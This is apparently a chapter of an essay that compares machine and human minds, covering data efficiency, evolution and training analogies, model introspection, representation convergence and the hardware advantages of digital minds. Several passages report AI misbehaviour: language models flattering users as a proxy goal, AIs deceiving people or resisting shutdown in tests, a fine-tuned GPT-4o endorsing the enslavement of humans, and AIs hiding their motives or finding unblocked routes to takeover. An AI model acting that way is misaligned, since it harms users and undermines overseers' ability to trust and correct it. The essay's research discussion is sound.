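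Warstadt and colleagues report that the best models in the first round beat Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words, on the contest's tests. Much of what those tests measure evidently does not require trillions of words. However, the winners had an advantage because they fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. As Bazin and colleagues point out, such models can't produce sentences as a speaker does, so they are poor models of a child.

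Bazin and colleagues also found that models trained on realistic amounts of language generally score below people on tests of grammar. Even this comparison favours the models, because most of them go through the same text several times. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words, while a child hears each conversation once. The organisers of the early rounds defended repetition by arguing that people go back over their memories, but Bazin and colleagues think the organisers gave no good reason to treat remembering as similar to rereading.

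Making the data more like a child's has not reliably helped. Teams have often presented simple sentences before complex ones, mostly without success. Speech addressed to children made up only about 10 per cent of the training data for the winner of the BabyLM contest's second round, and one third-round winner used none. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), researchers trained models on dialogue and then used reinforcement learning. Their best model scored 56 per cent on the main grammar test, against 72 per cent for the contest's standard model. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese, which will show whether these findings hold beyond English.

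People still learn language from much less of it than machines do, probably more because of how they learn than because of what they hear.

### Whether evolution counts as pre-training

One explanation is that a child does not start from nothing. If evolution has already trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years, it is misleading to compare a child's few years of learning with a model's entire training. Buckman takes this view in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He compares human evolution to a model's training, in which gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step. He compares human learning to what the model learns from the text in front of it, which doesn't change the weights.

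In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training of a model. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers, who try out designs for learning systems.

The size of the genome supports Byrnes's view that people learn almost all of their knowledge of the world after birth. The genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. A trillion words of text, at six bytes a word, take up about 6,000 gigabytes, or 8,000 times as much. Byrnes compared the genome with the more than 100 trillion connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. He later conceded that the number of connections is a poor guide to how much the brain stores, since connections in a perfectly regular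 grid would store nothing, but he still holds his view about learning.

A small genome can still make a large difference to learning. The code that trains a language model is also tiny compared with the finished model, and a better learning method can vastly reduce the data needed. Genes may also supply some specific content, which one commenter on Pope's essay thought could plausibly include a concept like "snake".

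Evolution therefore seems to have given people an excellent way of learning and a set of instincts, but very few facts. Pre-training gives a model a great many facts and some ability to learn from new text. Buckman's comparison describes this ability to learn from new text. Astra used it to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But if we count evolution as part of a child's training, we should also count the decades of research that went into the machine's learning method.

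### Memory after training

A person's brain keeps changing throughout life, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed once its developers release it, so conversations don't change them. During a conversation, the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, serves as its working memory.

Byrnes uses an example from economics to show how people and models like GPT-3 learn differently. Someone learns that people usually buy less of a thing when its price goes up, then reads that many studies find no loss of jobs from a minimum wage. She works out a subtler view that accounts for both, and from then on she can build on it. Her brain does this the same way whether she is studying or solving a problem at work. In a model like GPT-3, the weights would change if the contradiction came up during training, but not during use. Byrnes compares a mind that could not keep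 updating itself to a person with amnesia.

Developers make up for this with software. A model can write notes to a file and read them later. In *retrieval*, a program searches a store of documents and puts the relevant passages into the context window. These substitutes had become very effective by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got almost full marks on ARC-AGI-3 once the software kept the model's reasoning as well as its notes.

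A model that relies on notes has to recognise in advance what will matter, then find and reread the note each time it needs it. Notes can hold facts and plans, but they may not be able to hold a skill that takes thousands of attempts to acquire, just as nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a written description.

*Continual learning*, in which a system's weights keep changing as it works, would remove this limit. One obstacle is that training on new material can damage what a network has already learned. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that public models could build up knowledge only within a context window or while their developers were training them. The ARC results of late 2026 show great progress within the context window but are not evidence of continual learning. Lasting improvements in these models still come mainly from developers training and releasing new versions.

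Continual learning would also make safety tests less informative. When a model's weights are fixed, developers can test it before release and expect customers to get the same system. Byrnes doubts that such tests could give much confidence in an AI that keeps acquiring new ideas, because its aims might change too. He says he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and is still "radically uncertain" about what humanity will be like in the future.

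### Proxies in evolution and in training

Evolution and training both select for a high score, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can produce a mind that wants something other than the score. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct. Squirrels with this urge survived more winters without needing to understand what winter was. Similarly, it was easier for genes to make sugar taste good than to give our ancestors a concept of nutrition. Until people invented sweets, a liking for sugar was a good *proxy* for healthy eating, meaning that the two usually went together.

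Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce proxies too, since it strengthens whatever most easily improves the score. They point to language models that flatter their users. When people rate answers, a model that helps them and a model that merely gets them to say it helped may earn the same score. If so, the ratings alone cannot determine which kind of model training produces.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the obvious objection that evolution has no goals for people to have missed, but accepts that the argument doesn't need evolution to have goals if we treat reproductive success as a score, like a model's training error.

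Pope's objections are harder to answer. Every human brain starts learning afresh, so Pope regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs on different data, not as one person trained in ancient Africa and then moved to a city full of ice cream. We should therefore expect them to want different things, and the difference isn't evidence that a single trained system will change its behaviour when it meets something new. Developers can also correct what an AI learns, whereas evolution can't correct what a brain learns during a lifetime. Pope compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution to studying a car maker that used land mines as hubcaps to find out why other cars might explode.

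Newer training methods may resemble evolution more closely than older ones did. One commenter on Pope's essay suggested that a model that reasons at length before training scores the result is a little like an animal that lives a whole life before evolution "scores" its offspring. Another replied that training can also score the reasoning itself and that, unlike a newborn animal, a model brings earlier learning to each problem. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to animal breeding. Breeders choose the traits they want, which is closer to what developers do, but they also get traits they never chose, such as the breathing problems of flat-faced dogs.

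Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike training to support detailed predictions. In 2021 he expected engineers to design a humanlike learning system themselves, as the Wright brothers designed their aeroplane, rather than evolve one. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he therefore replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. She gives humans a brain that learns, along with drives such as hunger, pain and a taste for sugar, so that they will spread their genes. She tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, is satisfied, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds them using contraception, playing video games and taking drugs to suppress their hunger.

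Pope's point about separate training runs doesn't refute this version. The drives Ev gave people stayed the same while their inventions changed what they learned from, and developers who choose an AI's rewards could be in her position if the AI also begins to transform its surroundings. Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have replied that Ev should be fairly pleased, because people have not died out and most still want children. Byrnes answers that this depends on exactly what she wanted. If people replaced their DNA with a substitute that never caused cancer, she might be delighted or appalled, and nothing about the humans she tested would have shown which.

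The story is less convincing as a forecast, because Ev stayed away for 100,000 years. Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a big difference, but doubts people could keep up with an AI that kept making discoveries by itself. Developers may also gain more control over training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, is developing what it calls "intentional design", which uses knowledge of those workings to influence what a network learns from each example. If this works on large models, developers could catch a proxy such as flattery while it is forming, which neither evolution nor Ev could do.

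## How far machine minds resemble human minds

Training could produce a mind similar to a human one, even though it is very unlike evolution and childhood, because different processes can arrive at similar results. Birds and bats, for example, evolved wings separately, and both fly by flapping them. A language model also learns from the writing of millions of people, which no animal has ever done. Its resemblance to a human mind affects how well people can predict it, because most of what they know about minds comes from living among humans.

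### The space of possible minds

In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman argued that a mind has many separate abilities and that other minds may have some of them and lack others, so minds differ in many ways at once, often by jumps. He rejected both the idea that a single line separates things with minds from things without them and the idea that minds form a smooth scale from simple to complex. He wanted researchers to map the differences among people, animals and machines instead of arguing over which of them really had minds.

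Sloman's *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002) divides a mind like ours into three layers. The oldest reacts automatically to whatever triggers it, a newer one imagines what might happen and makes plans, and the newest monitors the other two and partly redirects them. Insects may have only the reactive layer, and rats may lack the monitoring one. Everyday words such as "awareness" and "emotion" each cover a loose cluster of abilities that adult humans happen to have together. A flea and a chimpanzee are both aware, but in different senses. The question of whether a machine is "aware" may therefore have no answer until someone specifies which ability they mean.

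Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* maps the possible kinds of mind, with all human minds inside a tiny dot. Sexual reproduction keeps them there, because a complicated organ needs many genes that work together. If two parents had brains of quite different designs, their child would inherit a mixture of parts that didn't fit. Around the dot is a larger region of minds that are smarter than ours but that we would still recognise as people. Around that is a still larger region of whatever those minds might become, and all other possible minds lie outside it. Two AI designs could differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia, so the category "AIs" is probably too broad for a single prediction about what its members will do.

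Yudkowsky supports this by counting possible minds. A trillion bits can specify about two to the power of a trillion different designs. Each design is another chance to disprove a claim that all such minds do something, or to confirm a claim that at least one does. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) also treats every mind as software, and proves that there are infinitely many.

The wide range of possible minds is a good reason to distrust claims about what every intelligent machine must do. It is much less useful for predicting which machines people will build, because developers don't pick designs at random. Similarly, nearly every book in a library makes sense, even though nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish. Leading AI systems are much more alike than the range of possible minds would suggest, and Kelly and colleagues found that they even tend to miss the same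 easy questions. Researchers have to study trained systems to find out what kinds of minds training produces.

### Judging other minds by our own

To guess how a friend will feel after losing her job, most people imagine losing their own. This works without a theory of the brain because they are using one brain to model another of nearly the same design. LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out that we can safely assume a lot about a complete stranger, including that he feels happiness and anger, has the usual senses and speaks a language. When the other mind has a different design, imagining ourselves in its place only tells us how we would react.

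In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed insect-like aliens carrying off beautiful women. The illustrators presumably never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. They found her attractive themselves and imagined the alien would too. People who predict that AIs will turn on humanity in revenge for unpaid work make the same mistake by assuming, without argument, that a machine would have the feelings behind human resentment.

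Psychologists call the tendency to attribute human traits to nonhuman things *anthropomorphism*. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) argue that it depends on how readily knowledge about people comes to mind and seems to apply, how much someone wants to understand what a thing will do, and how much they want company. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* explains that, on their theory, people reason about a machine much as they reason about each other, starting from what they know of themselves. Language models make anthropomorphism especially tempting. According to *LLMorphism* (2026), for most of history almost anything that produced open-ended, meaningful language was a person, so fluent speech was a reliable sign of a mind. The paper also describes a reverse mistake, in which people notice that models write like humans and conclude that their own minds must work like language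 models.

It is just as wrong to assume that something unlike a person can't do what people do. In 1989 Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him and that no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. In 1996 Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match but lost the next one in 1997. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching enormous numbers of positions and judging each with a fairly crude rule. Today's best chess programs include a neural network that judges positions at a glance, and they would play worse without it. Something like intuition does help, as Kasparov thought, but a machine didn't need it to beat him.

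The pawn sacrifice also shows that a machine can be humanlike in one way and not in others. Deep Blue's behaviour was humanlike enough to astonish a world champion, but its method was very different from his. It also didn't share his motives, since it didn't enjoy chess or long to be the best at it. We therefore need separate evidence for likeness in behaviour, method and motives.

### A model that predicts human choices

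In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model built to match human behaviour, in *Nature*. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, a little further on this text to predict each person's next choice.

Researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices were not in its training data. Its average logarithmic score was −0.44, equivalent to always giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent. Models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment averaged −0.56, or about 57 per cent. Llama, the model that was trained further to make Centaur, did slightly worse than these specialised models. Centaur also predicted people's choices well when experimenters changed the story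 around a task, for instance from spaceships to magic carpets.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is a step towards modelling only behaviour. Centaur includes no proposal about how people remember or decide, and the same approach could fit almost any record of behaviour, including non-human behaviour. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven. If Centaur predicted people's choices by working as their minds do, its memory should have a similar limit.

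*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes judging such models by both their performance and the mechanisms that produce it. It argues that Centaur's supporters infer human-likeness mainly from matching results and rely too much on a supposed resemblance between neural networks and the brain. Binz and colleagues do have some evidence about the model's internals, since activity in Centaur's network predicted people's brain activity better after the extra training. This suggests that the network holds some of the same information as the brain, such as how attractive each option is, but the two could use it differently.

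Centaur is still useful to psychologists. Where it predicts people better than an existing theory does, they know that the theory has missed something.

### How a model adds two numbers

For simpler tasks, researchers can examine the method directly. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a stand-in for the network out of parts whose roles they could identify, and followed which parts influenced which. They found two calculations happening in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer. The other works out only the last digit, using something like a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is anywhere from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

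When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The answer and the explanation both look human, but the explanation doesn't match the method Claude used. This is probably because Claude learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but learned to add separately, by having to produce the right number straight away.

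Like machines, people misdescribe their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

A model's reports about itself can nevertheless depend on what is happening inside it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by inserting the pattern of activity for a concept into a model's network and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it. That is impressive, but a method with this success rate would be a poor way to check a model's motives.

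### Whether models arrive at the same concepts

A machine could use unfamiliar methods and still sort the world into much the same categories as people do. Most research on this compares neural networks with each other. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called its *representation* of that input, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text.

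Huh and colleagues tested whether vision networks and language models represent the same things in similar ways, using about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two sets of ten overlapped. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 1 per cent. The overlap was larger for better language models, reaching about 16 per cent. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or a sign that large differences remained.

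Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a larger network can score higher on measures of how similarly networks represent the same inputs just because it is larger. One can correct for this by shuffling the captions among the pictures, recalculating the score many times, and counting only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produce. After such a correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs showed little convergence. The networks' representations still matched in which inputs were near neighbours, but not in the distances between them, much as the London Underground map shows which stations are neighbours but not how far apart they are.

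This conclusion is also disputed. Researchers often compare many layers of one network with many layers of another and keep the best match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best-match score can itself remove the trend, so the overall arrangements may be converging after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near neighbours or the whole arrangement.

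*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming that representations converge across neural networks and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations. It also objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. A more modest reading is that networks learn similar statistics from similar data. People took the photographs and wrote the captions in that data, so some of what the networks share may reflect what people find worth recording.

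Neural networks and people probably agree to some extent about which things are similar, but this is only weak evidence that they have the same goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect good predictors to agree about the world whatever their goals. For example, a shepherd and a wolf have different goals, but both need to tell a sheep from a bush.

### What human motives owe to biology

Human motives come partly from having a body that can starve or bleed and from having ancestors who had to find mates and raise children. A machine has neither, so it may lack motives that every human society takes for granted.

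| Human motive | What it did for our ancestors | A machine's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Made them find food | Its owners supply the electricity |
| Pain | Made them protect injured parts of the body | Training can correct its errors without anything hurting |
| Fatigue | Made them rest before they did themselves harm | Software needs no sleep |
| Love of family | Helped relatives who shared their genes | It has no parents or children in this sense |
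| Desire for status | Brought them allies, mates and food | It has no need of these, but training may reward it for winning approval |

A language model can write movingly about all five because people have written about them, so its words alone are not evidence that it has any of them. What it has instead depends on what training rewarded. As the table's last row shows, this could resemble a human motive but have a different origin.

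Some emotions may also be useful to any mind that has to act quickly. Sloman's model of the mind includes a fast alarm system that can interrupt slower thinking when danger or a brief opportunity appears. It must work too fast for reasoning, so it relies on simple patterns and sometimes goes off by mistake. Engineers might give a robot something like fear so that it can react quickly too.

Concern for other people is less likely to arise without deliberate effort. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too. But they would need good social motives, and he thinks nobody yet knows what code would produce them. He is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns as a brain does, whereas today's language models might partly pick up human motives from text.

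### What a model takes from human writing

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the best reason to expect language models' motives to form around human concepts. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he points out that evolution could not make people aim directly at spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept. Language models, by contrast, learn early on from human text what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so motives can form around those concepts when developers later train the models to behave well. Carlsmith also finds it striking how easily fairly basic methods have produced decent behaviour, including in situations somewhat unlike those in training.

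He accepts that a model could understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks people who worry about AI often weigh the evidence unevenly. They took the strange behaviour of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a sign that AI is hard to control, but did not take the scarcity of such incidents since then as a sign that control may be easier than they feared.

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting people is different from being a person. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She doesn't have to get drunk to do this, and she would do worse if she did, because she might confuse one drunk with another. People often predict anger by feeling a little of it themselves, but this works because their brains are alike. A network that starts with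 random weights can't rely on that similarity. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore regard a model's kind words as a mask, with something unknown and not very human behind it.

The actress is a good answer to the claim that a system must become human to imitate humans. But she had a personality before she went to the bar, while a network has none before training. At least at first, learning to predict people shapes both a language model's humanlike behavior and whatever lies behind it. Developers then train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, in nearly all its conversations. An actress who had no other life and never left the stage might come to resemble her part. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out that a model could do the same, but they think the claim needs further argument.

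A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues gives the idea some support. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance claiming that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

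The assistant's code was insecure either way, so the model seems to have learned what sort of character would write it for an unsuspecting user. In human writing, people who secretly sabotage their customers tend to be bad in other ways too. The model's concept of a bad character is therefore quite humanlike, but its response to training is not, since a programmer who spent a week writing careless code would not end up in favour of enslaving humanity.

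Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems are strange, and he finds some of the reasoning models have produced in tests a little creepy. But as of November 2025, he knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had misbehaved in pursuit of a truly alien goal. AIs that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly seemed to be trying to finish a task, to be helpful or harmless, or to act out a recognisable character. A few may have valued survival or power for its own sake.

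### How humanlike an AI's motives must be

Yudkowsky and Soares think that strange motives would be fatal in a superintelligence. It could take over the world and reshape it to suit itself, and the result would probably be worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts that even slightly wrong goals could be disastrous if an AI pursued them without limit over the long term. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks an AI can still refuse even if its motive for refusing is somewhat wrong.

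He compares this with recognising cats. Adversarial examples show that image-recognition systems don't recognise cats quite as people do, but they usually identify a new cat well enough. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people may also disagree about such cases, and we don't normally conclude that one of them will lie to us when it matters.

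How much the difference between honesty and schmonesty matters depends on how the AI chooses what to do. Suppose that, out of every thousand plans, schmonesty permits one that honesty forbids. An AI that thinks of one ordinary plan and checks that it is schmonest will seldom act dishonestly. An AI that searches through a million plans for the most profitable one will find about a thousand that are schmonest but dishonest, and if deception is more profitable, it may well choose one of those.

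Carlsmith considers a more general version of this, the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, one of the main difficulties. If developers give an AI a motive that rules out one route to power, it may find a similar route that the motive doesn't rule out. Even an AI whose honesty was exactly like a human's might find a way to take over without lying. Humanlike motives would make an AI easier to predict in new situations, but would not be enough to make it safe.

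It is also unclear whether an AI needs human-like motives to be safe. Carlsmith knows of no good argument that a small error in an AI's motives for refusing power would usually lead it to seize power. Safety depends on how an AI behaves when it has a real opportunity to do harm, and developers have to judge this mostly from situations in which it has none. An AI that was hiding its motives could make that evidence worthless. Carlsmith does think likeness to people is important in one respect, which he discusses in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to keep AIs smarter than humans from seeking power. He wants less capable AIs to help researchers find an alternative before anyone builds a superintelligence that way.

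## What running on computers makes possible: speed, size, copying and editing

Whether or not an AI's motives turn out humanlike, it will run on very different hardware from a brain. Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) had already described many of the same advantages. (An *upload* is a hypothetical human mind moved into software.) Both lists are older than today's language models, so we can now check which of the advantages real systems have.

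### Neurons, processors and the speed of thought

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals to others by *firing*, or sending out a brief electrical pulse. Bostrom puts the peak rate at about 200 pulses a second (200 Hz). A modern processor takes about two billion steps a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times as many. If machines thought ten million times as fast as people, they could do a year's thinking in about three seconds. Ngo argues similarly that transistors pass signals four million times as fast as neurons, so an AGI might do years or decades of human thinking in minutes or hours.

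But the ratio between the speeds of neurons and processors doesn't measure how much faster a computer can think, because a neuron's pulse and a processor step do very different amounts of work. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, while a processor step may be a single addition. The brain also has nearly 100 billion neurons working at once. A language model that used a trillion weights for each piece of text would need a multiplication and an addition for every weight, or about two trillion operations per piece. At one operation per step, a 2 GHz processor would take nearly 17 minutes to produce part of a word. AI chips are much faster only because, like the brain, they do a great many operations at once.

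The ratio of processor speed to neuron speed also depends on which firing rate one picks. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates that neurons fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Using that average instead of the peak rate raises the ratio to at least two billion.

Comparing how fast models and people produce words is more informative. By 2025, commercial language models commonly wrote around 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 75 English words, though speeds varied a good deal. People speak at about two and a half words a second, so such a model was roughly 30 times as fast as a person talking. This comparison overstates the model's advantage on hard problems, where it may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

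Processors have an enormous advantage in tasks that take many steps in a row. Bostrom calculated that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. He thought a mind would gain a lot by combining the brain's talent for recognising patterns with fast step-by-step calculation. Language models already do this when they recognise the type of problem, then write and run a program that works through a million cases.

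Signals travel faster in computers too. Nerve fibres carry them at up to 120 metres a second, while light covers 300 million. Bostrom asks how large a brain could be if a signal had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. In the 5 milliseconds of a single crossing, a nerve signal covers 120 × 0.005 = 0.6 metres. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, some 80 times that of a human brain. For an electronic system Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, a sphere a little over 1,000 kilometres across and about the size of a dwarf planet. (That figure fits signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, close to their speed in glass fibre.)

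A very large machine could not run as fast as its parts, because signals take time to cross it. Light travels only 15 centimetres during one step of a 2 GHz processor, and a processor that waited 10 milliseconds for a reply would lose 20 million steps. Engineers who want a very fast mind must keep it compact or give its distant parts work they can do without constantly exchanging data.

### How much computation a brain does

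Carlsmith, who then worked for a foundation that funds research on AI risk, tried to estimate how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do. He measured it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is an addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers.

Carlsmith mainly estimates this by counting the signals that cross *synapses*, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this range plausibly covers learning as well, and that the brain's other signalling mechanisms would add little.

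A second method starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of seeing. Moravec estimated that it does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second, but he assumed that it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that imitate its output more closely suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times as large, depending on whether one compares weight, synapses, energy use or something else. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second from Moravec's figure and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ from the networks.

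Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that doing so takes more than 10²¹. The millionfold gap between his two figures reflects how little anyone knows about how the brain processes information. He doesn't call any number "equivalent" to the brain. Similarly, someone building a brick bridge next to a steel one can ask how many bricks would be enough, but no number of bricks is equivalent to the steel.

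In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ in the less precise arithmetic that AI developers use. By Carlsmith's best guess, one chip has had enough raw power for several years. Nobody knows how to make a single chip do everything a person's mind does, so either his guess is too low or we lack the right software. Carlsmith himself warned that creating the right software might be very hard, and that training a system takes far more computation than running it.

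The brain still uses much less power, roughly 20 watts. One H100 chip can draw 700, and a large model runs on several at once. This matters less to the argument about AI risk than one might expect, because a company can buy more electricity for its models, while a person can't use more electricity to think harder.

### Faster processors and more processors

Computing power has grown in recent decades mainly because engineers put more processors to work side by side, not because each became much faster. How far this speeds up a task depends on how much of the task the processors can divide between them. If n processors can share a fraction f of the work, *Amdahl's law* says that the whole task goes faster by a factor of

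1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose an investigation would take one AI 100 days, with 90 spent reading company records and 10 spent on a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. 1,000 copies of the AI could divide up the reading and finish it in 0.09 days, but the reasoning would still take 10 days, so the investigation would finish 9.9 times as fast. The table shows how many times as fast different numbers of copies could complete a task.

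| Share of the work that copies can divide | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | A million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Language models can read a long document almost all at once, because the calculations for different words can run side by side, but they write one piece of text at a time, because each new piece depends on the ones before it.

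Sotala adds a reply from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. The 1,000 copies could still spend the full 100 days on the investigation, with 10 days for reasoning as before, but read 1,000 times as many records. They might then find something a single investigator would have missed.

Faster processors, by contrast, shorten every part of the thinking. Sotala points out that even a 10 per cent advantage in speed amounts to more than an extra month each year. Neither kind of hardware shortens the wait for something outside the computer, such as a crop growing.

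### Size, memory and stamina

The birth canal and the energy available from food limit the size of a human brain, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Greater size seems to help with intelligence. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Sotala cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among people and across species. But size can't fully explain differences in intelligence, since a sperm whale's brain is five times the size of ours.

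Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks current language models know thousands of times as much as any one person, even though they have far fewer connections than a brain. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he compared about a trillion connections in a model with 100 trillion in a person. He thinks models fit more knowledge into fewer connections by storing what different things have in common. When he asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, it answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. A network that has learned the general idea of a chain reaction needs to store only how each example differs.

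Working memory is the information someone can keep in mind and use at one moment, and people can hold only four or five items in it. Bostrom warns against comparing this directly with a computer's memory chips, because a single item, such as "the French Revolution", may stand for a great deal. He suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might immediately see complicated relationships that people have to work out laboriously. A language model can already take in several books at once, but GPT-5 did poorly on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of working memory, so the amount of text that fits is not a good measure of how much of it the model can use.

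Bostrom mentions an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits (125 megabytes), far less than a cheap phone can store. This estimate is very uncertain. If each synapse held one independent bit, the total would be at least 100,000 times as large.

Computers also don't get tired. People work well for a few hours a day, and their brains start to deteriorate after a few decades. Sotala imagines an employer who copies an upload when it is rested and motivated, then replaces it with the saved version whenever it tires. Language models already work this way, since every new conversation starts from the same weights. But a fresh copy has no memory of what the last one did unless the software has saved notes.

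### Knowledge that survives its hardware

Hinton has argued since 2023 that the biggest difference between digital and biological minds is that digital ones can be copied. A digital computer is built to follow instructions exactly, so two computers with the same weights and the same program will do the same calculation. This exactness requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. Brains need less of both because each one learns to use the quirks of its own cells, but this means its connections would be useless in another brain whose cells behave a little differently.

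In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls the brain's kind of computing "mortal", because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Older people can pass on some of what they know only by getting younger people to imitate what they say and do, which he describes as slow and painful. Digital minds are immortal in the sense that anyone who has kept the weights can run them on new hardware.

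Producing a person who can do skilled work takes nine months and then two or three decades, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to 18. A copy of a trained model has all the original's skills as soon as it is running. The economist Robin Hanson concluded that owners would keep making copies as long as each earned more than its hardware cost, which would drive wages for that kind of work down to the price of running a computer.

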